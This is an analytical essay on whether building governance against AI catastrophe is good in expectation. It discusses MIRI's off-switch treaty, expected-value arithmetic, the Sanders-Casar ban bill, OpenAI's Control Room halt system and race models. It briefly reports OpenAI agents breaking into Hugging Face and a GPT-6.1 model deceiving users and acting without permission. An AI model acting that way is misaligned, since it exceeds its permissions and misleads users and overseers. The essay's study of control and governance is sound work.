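# Is it good in expectation to build governance that prevents AI catastrophe?

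## What the claim says

AI governance is the laws, agreements, standards and institutions that people use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it deals with familiar harms such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. Another part deals with the possibility that superintelligence, meaning future AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, could kill or permanently disempower much of humanity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, and some of their staff think this could lead to human extinction. Other researchers think the danger is remote, or too vaguely described to assess.

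The general claim is that building governance that prevents AI catastrophe is good in expectation, meaning that the world would be better off, on average over what might happen, with institutions able to prevent one. Writers on this second kind of governance mostly take this for granted. Whether it is a truism, as it sounds, depends largely on what "catastrophe" means.

### An off switch for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants states to build what it calls an off switch. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal (April 2026) defines the off switch as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity shut down unsafe AI systems and projects, and verify that nobody was continuing them in secret.

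*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by four MIRI researchers, shows how such governance could work day to day. The United States and China lead a coalition of states that controls the specialised chips companies use to train AI. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the limit. Anyone who owns more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility, where inspectors have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. Intelligence and police agencies look for hidden chips through supply-chain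 records, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. If the members agree to stop, each can check that the others' large computing centres have stopped too.

This is one design among many, and a person can accept the general claim while rejecting every number in it.

### The terms

A governance mechanism is a lasting set of rules, institutions and means of enforcement that changes what AI developers, users and states do. The inspectorate above is an example, but a company's decision to hold back a single model is not, because it doesn't commit the company to do the same with later models.

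A catastrophe is an outcome that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes. In extinction, every human dies. In irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses any real influence over its long-term course and any way of regaining it, though people might stay alive and even prosper. The paper points out that avoiding one of these outcomes does not show that humanity has avoided the others.

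The baseline is what would happen if people did not build the governance in question. It already contains some governance, and probably more each year. In April 2026, governments mostly left the key decisions to the AI companies, a situation MIRI calls "Light-Touch". On June 12, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* records that suspension and also reports that the median expert on its panel gives an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

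The present light-touch approach could also give way to something worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), the longer paper behind MIRI's summary, compares the off switch with a "US National Project", in which Washington races to build superintelligence before its rivals. The paper rates the risk of losing control of AI as high under both the light-touch approach and the national project. It rates the risk of bad lock-in (a harmful state of the world that becomes practically impossible to change) as middling under the light-touch approach and high under the national project. The off switch therefore looks better to someone who expects a state-run race than to someone who expects the present approach to continue.

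Finally, an option is good in expectation when the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is higher than the alternative's. A treaty can therefore be good in expectation and still end badly.

### Capacity and use

Barnett and Scher want a halt eventually, but their main request is that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They add that building an off switch does not commit anyone to using it.

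A much larger group has since asked for something similar. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement warning that society "may need the option to buy time" and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). More than 1,100 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want mechanisms ready before anyone needs them; Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that they are not calling for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. Four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what "pacing" AI would mean or how to implement it.

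Barnett and Scher think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. This seems about half right. Someone who thinks a halt today would be foolish can still want the ability to call one in 2030. But the capacity has effects even when no halt is in force. Inspectors are on site and agencies are tracking chips from the first day, and whoever controls them may find other uses for that power. Barnett and Scher concede some risk of abuse for authoritarian ends, which they hope careful design and multilateral enforcement would reduce. The capacity lowers the probability of catastrophe only if someone would use it in time, or if its existence eases the race between states. Judging whether it is good in expectation therefore requires estimating how likely it is to be used well, misused or not used at all.

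### Two readings of "catastrophe"

What the general claim means depends on whether a permanent tyranny counts as a catastrophe. It would disempower nearly everyone forever, so the definition above seems to include it. But the tyrants would be human, and it is not obvious that "humanity" has lost control of its future when a few humans have all the control.

If "catastrophe" covers every terrible and irreversible outcome, including a tyranny that the governance itself produced, then governance that prevents catastrophe also prevents tyranny by definition. MIRI leans towards this broad meaning, since its list of catastrophes includes loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. On this reading, a chip inspectorate that grew into a world police state would not be evidence against the claim, because it would no longer be an example of governance that prevents catastrophe. An objector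 could still point to expense and delay, or doubt that the future being saved is worth having, but otherwise the claim is nearly true by definition. It is also nearly useless for making decisions, because nobody can tell in advance which real institutions would qualify.

If "catastrophe" covers only extinction and loss of control to AI, a governance mechanism can work exactly as its builders intended and still leave the world worse off, by controlling AI under a regime that never ends. On this narrow reading the claim can be false, and we need evidence to determine whether it is.

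The two versions are easy to confuse in an argument. A writer can get agreement to the broad version, which readers can readily accept, and then use that agreement to defend a mechanism that has been shown only to be able to stop dangerous training runs.

### The premises

Behind the narrow claim stands an argument with four premises:

1. Without governance, the probability of catastrophe is substantial.
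2. Governance can lower it.
3. The future saved is better than the one avoided.
4. The costs and new dangers are smaller than the gain.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is one way to support the premise that the danger is substantial. It holds that some technology will by default devastate civilisation unless the world governs itself far more tightly than it does now. Strictly, the argument needs only that governance makes catastrophe less likely, but the size of the risk limits how much governance can reduce it, so a risk of one in a thousand can fall by at most one in a thousand.

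Whether governance can lower the probability of catastrophe is a separate question. A person may be very frightened of AI and still think that no treaty would hold, or that a bad one would make catastrophe more likely, for instance by pushing development into secret military programmes.

People seldom state the premise about the value of the future, perhaps because it seems obvious, but it could be false. If the world that governance saves would contain more misery than good, saving it would do harm, and a more effective mechanism would do more harm.

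The last premise is a comparison, which Scher and colleagues make openly. They list their treaty's drawbacks: losing the benefits of more capable AI and the American lead in the technology, leaks of sensitive information through inspection, losses to industry and financial markets, and "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They accept these drawbacks because they judge that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous.

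These premises are also in tension. Stricter inspection probably lowers the chance of catastrophe more, but it probably also gives more power to whoever runs the inspectorate.

### The test as an inequality

In the narrow sense of "catastrophe", p0 is the probability of catastrophe at the baseline and p1 is the probability with governance. S is the value lost in a catastrophe, and C is the value lost to the ordinary downsides of the governance (money spent, delayed benefits, lost privacy). The governance also adds a probability q of tyranny, and T is the value lost to that tyranny.

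If V is the value of a future in which nothing goes wrong, the world without the governance is worth V − p0 × S in expectation. With the governance it is worth V − p1 × S − C − q × T. Subtract one from the other, V drops out, and governance is good in expectation when

(p0 − p1) × S > C + q × T

The left side is the gain from a lower probability of catastrophe, and the right side is what people give up for it. The numbers below are invented only to show the arithmetic. The probability of catastrophe is 10% without governance and 6% with it. A catastrophe destroys 100 units of value, the ordinary cost is 1 unit, and a tyranny destroys 80 units.

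| Added probability of tyranny (q) | Gain | Cost, C + q × T | Good in expectation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4 | 1 + 1.6 = 2.6 | Yes |
| 4% | 4 | 1 + 3.2 = 4.2 | No |

The break-even point is q = 3.75%. Two people can therefore agree about AI, the treaty's effect on it and how bad tyranny is, and still reach opposite conclusions because their estimates of q, which nobody knows how to measure, differ by two percentage points.

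The broad reading counts tyranny as a catastrophe. With the same numbers and q = 4%, the total probability of catastrophe is then 10% without governance and 6% + 4% = 10% with it. Because the mechanism doesn't lower the total, it doesn't count as governance that prevents catastrophe, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim.

The term q is an addition to a risk that exists anyway. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies now among the ten largest economies will have turned authoritarian by 2040. This is not an estimate of permanent tyranny, since such governments might not last, but it suggests that the baseline carries some of that risk. Scher and colleagues believe q is negative, meaning that they expect less authoritarian risk under their treaty than on the present course. Barnett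 and Scher were more cautious in 2025, when they gave the off switch the same middling rating for bad lock-in as the light-touch approach, which implies a q of about zero.

Under the inequality, a high p0 supports a particular mechanism only together with some view of p1, C and q, but people often argue from p0 alone. For example, Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, which may be true but concerns only p0. The formula also simplifies the problem. Its user has to put extinction and tyranny on one scale of value, and S stands for a single loss, although Sienicki and Sienicki describe three endings that may not be equally bad.

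### Current estimates

Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from practically zero to well over half. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the probability, by 2100, of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there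 really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this was his personal view and that he considers the risk from present models low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, called 10% within a decade not unreasonable but said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

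Some researchers reject forecasts of human extinction from AI altogether. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she thinks these forecasts fail that standard. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers about what worries them most. Existential risk was not the main answer. This is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems, because a researcher can worry most about a likely, moderate harm and still give a catastrophe a 5% chance.

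Of these figures, only Williams's is clearly an estimate of p0. Most of the others are all-things-considered forecasts, which average over worlds where governments act and worlds where they don't. Someone who accepted the invented numbers above and gave the treaty a 50% chance would answer 8% on a survey, even though their p0 is 10%. If governance helps, these forecasts understate p0, especially when the forecaster expects governments to act.

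Few estimates separate the two cases. The closest come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years, once assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic result. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%, but all 24 stayed above 5%. The experts evidently believe that governance can lower the danger and that ordinary measures leave much of it in place. Their percentages cannot be put directly into the inequality, because the study's threshold for "catastrophic", a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, was far lower than the one used here. The study also counted global authoritarian lock-in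 as catastrophic, so its figures for p0 and p1 include some harm that belongs under q.

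## How the claim differs from the choice of specific constraints

People who agree that governance can lower the danger from AI often disagree about every rule anyone has proposed. They can do so consistently, because the general claim concerns a whole class of institutions, while a specific constraint is one particular measure, such as a pause, a licence or a ban. Debates about AI policy tend to run four claims together:

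1. The possibility claim: some governance that people could build would be good.
2. The average claim: the governance that politics is likely to produce would be good on average.
3. The net-benefit claim: this constraint would do more good than harm.
4. The justification claim: somebody would be right to impose this constraint.

On the narrow reading of "catastrophe", the general claim is close to the average claim. The broad reading counts bad regimes as catastrophes, which rules them out by definition and makes the general claim only slightly stronger than the possibility claim.

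Each claim on the list can be true while the next is false. An honest, competent inspectorate that closes only dangerous projects is possible, but a legislature writing rules under pressure from lobbyists, a month after a frightening incident, may well create something else. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, grants that AI could be extremely dangerous but doubts that the federal government could regulate it, citing the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025. The column concedes that the loss proves nothing about an AI regulator, and the evidence is thin, but the two views are consistent with each other.

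Building governance to prevent AI catastrophe can be good in expectation even if a particular measure does harm. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) repeats what he told the US Senate in 2023, that the country needs an AI agency. But he opposes a bill that would create one because it also contains a permanent ban.

A policy can have a net benefit without being justified. Suppose a government could lower the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point by secretly detaining the hundred most capable AI researchers for five years. The expected benefits might outweigh the harms, but hardly anyone would call the detentions justified, since the researchers have broken no law and had no hearing.

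### An example with three kinds of regime

Suppose laws meant to prevent AI catastrophe turn out in one of three ways, to which we assign invented values relative to the baseline. A well-designed regime is worth +10. An empty one, which costs money and prevents nothing, is worth −1. A harmful one is worth −15, perhaps because it drives development into hiding.

| Regime | Value | Favourable odds | Unfavourable odds |
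| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well designed | +10 | 50% | 35% |
| Empty | −1 | 30% | 30% |
| Harmful | −15 | 20% | 35% |
| Average | | +1.7 | −2.05 |

With the favourable odds, the average is 5 − 0.3 − 3 = +1.7, so the claim about the average is true even though one regime in five is a disaster. The unfavourable odds give an average of 3.5 − 0.3 − 5.25 = −2.05, which makes the claim false, but more than a third of the regimes are still well worth having. Someone who distrusts politics in general can therefore consistently support a good bill.

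The only difference between the two columns is that fifteen percentage points have moved from "well designed" to "harmful". If the chance of an empty regime stays at 30%, the average turns negative once the chance of a harmful one passes 26.8%. A shift of that size could easily depend on whether technically competent staff or the largest AI company's lobbyists write the rules, or on whether a committee writes them over a year or a ministry writes them in an emergency. Nobody can measure these probabilities to within seven points. The claim about the average is therefore fragile for reasons that have little to do with AI.

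The calculation also assumes that society must keep whatever regime it gets. If legislators could recognise the empty and harmful regimes in advance and vote them down, those outcomes would be worth zero, and the average would rise to +5 with the favourable odds and +3.5 with the unfavourable ones. Voting down bad bills would therefore help make the claim about the average true, and supporters of AI governance who treat every objection to a bill as hostility to the cause are mistaken.

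### Reasons that other reasons can outweigh

Philosophers call a reason pro tanto if it counts in favour of something but other reasons can outweigh it. The reduction in extinction risk that a pause would bring is a pro tanto reason for a pause. An all-things-considered judgement weighs every reason, including what the alternatives would achieve. Someone can accept the reason for a pause and still conclude that a pause would be a mistake. The reason still counts when it is outweighed, so a person who rejects a pause because its drawbacks are too great still has a reason to look for a way of lowering the same risk with smaller drawbacks.

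The general claim supports a particular bill more weakly, as evidence of its likely value. If all you know about a bill is that its drafters want to prevent an AI catastrophe, your best estimate of its value is the average for the class, which is +1.7 with the favourable odds. Once you read the bill, you can estimate its value from its provisions instead. If they show that it belongs to the harmful fifth, the average is no reason to pass it.

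### The theory of the second best

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) shows why we can't judge a measure by how closely it resembles the ideal. The best outcome in an economy requires several conditions to hold together. If one of them can't be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best course, and moving closer to the ideal elsewhere can make things worse.

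A standard illustration is a monopoly that pollutes. Suppose buyers would pay 10 − Q for one more unit when firms already make Q units, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to the neighbours. The ideal economy has competition and a tax on pollution, and firms make 4 units. Now suppose the tax is politically impossible. Competing firms ignore the damage and make 8 units, which are worth 48 to buyers but cost 16 to make and do 32 worth of damage, for a net value of zero. A monopolist makes only 4 units, to keep the price up, for a net value of 8. Breaking up the monopoly would therefore satisfy one more of the ideal conditions but reduce the net value from 8 to zero.

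An ideal regime for AI might combine strict limits on training, honest inspectors and the participation of every capable state, but such participation may be out of reach for now. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) notes that a central argument against sweeping American restrictions has been that China would carry on while the United States slowed down. If it did, strict limits in one country could do less good than loose ones, or even do harm, if the lead passed to less careful developers.

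The theory doesn't show that this would happen, only that resembling one part of a good treaty isn't by itself a reason to favor a national law. Opponents of regulation can't use the theory to support their case either, because removing one rule from a badly regulated industry may not improve it.

### What justification adds to net benefit

Legitimacy requires that the people who must obey a rule have good reason to accept the authority of those who make and apply it. They may have such reason if, for instance, they elected the rule-makers, can vote them out and can challenge decisions in court.

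Courts in many countries judge whether a measure is proportionate by asking whether it would advance a proper aim, whether a milder measure would work as well, and whether the gain is worth the burden. For AI, the second question probably matters most, because reporting duties, licences and emergency powers all lie between doing nothing and a ban.

Rights limit what a state may do to an individual, even when doing it would be useful. A state may not normally imprison people for breaking a rule they could not have understood, or search homes for hidden chips without a warrant.

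The burdens also have to fall fairly. A halt would take more from a patient waiting for a treatment that AI might have helped find than from someone healthy, which is an argument for exempting medical systems. (On some views the interests of AI systems count here as well.)

Finally, harsher measures need stronger evidence. It takes little evidence to justify making companies report accidents, but a great deal to justify long prison terms. Supporters of strict measures reply that waiting for conclusive evidence may mean acting too late. They argue that ordinary law can work with vague definitions and late corrections because society survives a wrong verdict in a manslaughter trial, whereas extinction can't be reversed. This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for making the measures permanent, since the less anyone knows, the stronger the case for measures that a later government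 can undo.

Few people treat all of these conditions as absolute. Someone who expected extinction next year would accept intrusions they would reject if the risk were one in a thousand, so estimates of the danger affect what people consider justified as well as what they consider useful.

### What opinion polls show about legitimacy

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a public-opinion research centre, in which about eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the same poll, 64% called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said "too fast". Most respondents (67%) disapproved of President Trump's handling of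 AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.

These answers help supporters of constraints respond to the charge that they are forcing an elite worry on an indifferent public. They also count against the baseline, in which companies make most of the key decisions. That arrangement needs legitimacy too, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans tend not to trust the companies to manage AI responsibly by themselves, based on a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults.

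But a respondent who thinks that AI is moving too fast has not endorsed any particular threshold, agency or prison term. In the CBS survey, most people wanted AI development to slow down, very few wanted it to stop completely, and most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does. A law might have to sacrifice either the slowdown or the lead over China, and we can't tell from the answers which the public would give up. The AP-NORC figures suggest somewhat weaker support for competing with China, since slightly less than half of respondents rated it as highly important.

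Polls also provide no evidence about some of the other conditions, such as fairness, because a majority can favour an unfair law. Both surveys covered only Americans, whose opinions cannot make an agreement legitimate for anyone else it would bind.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Their one-page summary from earlier that month, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.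 The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public.

The definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks. The summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The sponsors' later press release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers systems that exceed human performance across most domains, along with any system able to destroy or disempower humanity. The difference is large because existing models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks.

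The narrower definition doesn't settle what the bill would prohibit, because the bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six listed traits, which include the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors say in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their description the bill would outlaw systems that the leading companies already run. Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) once without defining it.

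This argument convincingly shows that the bill reaches existing systems. Whether that counts against the bill depends on what one thinks of those systems. Anyone who wants to stop superintelligence before it exists has to prohibit something that comes earlier, and Casar openly wants to halt AI's capacity to develop new AI, so he may intend the bill to be this broad. The combination of broad traits, criminal liability for recklessness and long sentences is harder to defend. Competent engineers would disagree about what "could lead to" covers, and a person facing 20 years in prison is entitled to know in advance what the law forbids.

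Someone who accepts the general claim could raise other objections. Marcus thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting years, but calls a permanent and unilateral ban too broad and certain to leave the United States behind. He wrote on the day the summary came out, before the full text was available. "Unilateral" is a little unfair because the proposal also seeks international agreements, though the domestic ban would not depend on them. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more capable general systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. Both versions forbid the same dangerous project today, but Aguirre's gives companies an incentive to make it safe and would allow the prohibition to be lifted without an act of Congress.

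The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, has a similar view. Its chief executive praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. Blaze Media mainly worries that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model would become a political weapon.

These critics can accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and that institutions should prevent it. If their objections are decisive, then this bill is bad, but that is very little evidence against other proposals of its kind. The bill is also unlikely to pass in its present form. The Los Angeles Times reported that it faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, and by November Casar was calling a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. When asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the broader bill,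 so the problem of definition remains.

### OpenAI's reviews and its halt system

Companies can also set constraints on themselves. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, described two internal constraints in November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by employees and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next.

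The other constraint is a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* promises to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains the mechanism in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs model output, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still valid. If a monitoring system has cancelled it, the job gets no more output. If Control Room itself fails, every job is refused. Research jobs in which a model acts as an agent also need an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

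These are more than one-off decisions, since they apply to later models and the halt system is self-enforcing. But they fall just short of a full governance mechanism as defined earlier, because OpenAI can repeal them at any time.

They also do well where the Sanders-Casar bill does badly, because nobody goes to prison, the burden falls mostly on the company that chose it, and a mistaken halt only wastes some computing time. A supporter of governance would instead object that OpenAI's own executives decide what is safe enough, while the public, which would share in any catastrophe, has no vote. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, lets the company's leadership reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, although a board committee oversees these decisions. The November document is looser still, providing only that this group "may" review the company's determinations.

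There is also little outside evidence that the halt system works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has disclosed no independent test results and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many alarms were false. The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop a job, so they exclude the time a person or monitor needs to notice a problem.

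thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra earlier in the autumn, after tests found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor had and pressed ahead without permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Because safety and commercial interest both favored holding the model back, the episode is weak evidence of what the company would do if they conflicted. thezvi thought OpenAI's approach to safety cases would be a great advance if the company fully carried it out, but was unsure that it would be enough. Casar raised a more basic objection, telling reporters that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk.

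### Why 10% and 80% can lead to opposite views of a ban

Two people can accept the general claim and still disagree about a ban because one puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the other at 80%. Consider two invented measures, with a catastrophe again valued at −100. Light governance, with inspections and the ability to call a halt, removes a fifth of the risk for a total loss of 1. A ban removes half of the risk, but it loses 8 in benefits and adds a 5% chance of a tyranny valued at −80, which is another 4, for a total loss of 12.

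| Measure | Cost | Gain at 10% risk | Net | Gain at 80% risk | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light governance | 1 | 2 | +1 | 16 | +15 |
| Ban | 12 | 5 | −7 | 40 | +28 |

Both people prefer light governance to none. They could both have signed the AI company employees' statement of July 2026 and still disagreed about a ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill in a personal capacity, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course, which puts him towards the right-hand side of the table.

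With these numbers, light governance is better than nothing if the risk is above 5%, and a ban is better than nothing if the risk is above 24%. But the ban is better than light governance only if the risk is above about 37%. Someone who puts the risk at 30% should therefore prefer a ban to nothing, but vote against it if light governance is available. So showing that a ban has a net benefit over the baseline doesn't show that it is the right choice.

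People can disagree about a ban because of how long they expect it to last and when they think a pause should happen, as well as how high they think the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 80% but thinks a ban would collapse after a year, and so remove only a tenth of that risk, gains 8 but loses 12 and should oppose it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only the interests of people now alive. On many though not all of its assumptions, it favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. It also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Someone with this view would want the ability to halt AI development but would reject a permanent ban.

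People's estimates of the risk also affect whether they expect a ban to hold. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a reckless state might break a treaty if it saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. But it argues that building superintelligence would be "global suicide", and that governments that understood this would have much less reason to cheat. Someone who agrees can hope for wide compliance once the facts are known, while someone who puts the risk at 10% will expect other states to think the gamble is worth taking. But compliance depends on what governments believe, and in September 2026 Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

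## Whether catastrophe is likely without governance

Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ too much to settle whether AI development is dangerous without new governance, so the reasons behind them are more useful. The most general reason for worry comes from economics, and it doesn't assume any particular way that AI would get out of control.

### Why a developer may take too much risk

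Economists call a harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion can release a model now or test it for six more months. Releasing it now earns an extra $10 billion but adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $500 trillion. The expected harm to the world is $50 billion, far more than the $10 billion gain. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and releasing now still gains it $9.9 billion in expectation.

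Markets also tend to supply too little safety research, because it is what economists call a public good. A technique that makes models safer helps everyone, including rivals and people who never use AI, but the company that develops it pays the whole cost. Nielsen (2023) makes this point about safety in general in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He raises the idea of an "AI danger tax", somewhat like a carbon tax, but notes that future harms pose a difficulty for it.

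Competition makes both problems worse, because a less careful rival may overtake a company that spends six more months testing. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that racing is not in the racer's own interest, partly because people may overestimate the prize and partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* also disputes the comparison.

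If these critics are right, catastrophe is somewhat less likely without governance, because leaders who understood their own interests would be more willing to hold back. But a treaty would also be easier to keep, so the critics' argument doesn't clearly favour opponents of governance. And leaders who believe that the winner takes everything will race even if they are wrong.

### A model of the race

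Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model these incentives mathematically. In their model, firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is enormously valuable. Putting more into safety lowers the probability that AGI causes "doom", an existential catastrophe, but delays AGI. Doom hurts every firm, whichever one causes it.

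In equilibrium, each firm divides its resources in the way that is best for it, given what the others have chosen. Each firm counts a better chance of taking the prize from a rival as a gain, even though this isn't a gain for the firms as a group. They therefore all choose more speed than they would if they decided together. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

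The most striking result is that, above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, the expected value is positive. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The winner gains 100 if all goes well, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, all firms are equally likely to win, and each firm in the race adds five percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

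| Firms in the race | Probability of doom | Expected value of staying in | Expected value of dropping out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | +35 | −5 |
| 3 | 15% | +13.3 | −10 |
| 4 | 20% | 0 | −15 |
| 5 | 25% | −10 | −20 |
| 6 | 30% | −18.3 | −25 |

Suppose a firm gains 100 if it wins the race safely and loses 100 if the race ends in doom. With five firms, there is a 75% chance of a safe outcome, in which each firm has a one in five chance of winning, and a 25% chance of doom. Each firm's expected payoff is 15 minus 25, or −10, so all five would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if one firm drops out, the other four keep racing. The firm that left still faces a 20% chance of doom and can no longer win, so its expected payoff falls to −20. Each firm therefore does better by staying in.

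UChicago Harris (2026) reports that the researchers see this as one explanation for executives who warn publicly about AI, ask for regulation and spend billions on building it. Common rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep up. (Established firms may also like rules that keep newcomers out, so a request for regulation isn't proof of good faith.)

In the model, governments have several possible tools, but none works in every case. Merging firms reduces the pressure for speed. Limiting resources, such as computing power, always delays AGI, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Above a critical number, extra resources make AGI more dangerous, so a limit helps. Below that number, firms with more resources can increase both safety and speed, so a limit can make AGI more dangerous when it arrives. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that every cut in computing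 power makes the world safer, but it doesn't count against the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which is meant to stop the race entirely.

A firm can also help by committing to a slower and safer course. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible, presumably because a slower competitor is less of a threat. A public AI project that put safety before speed could make private developers more cautious.

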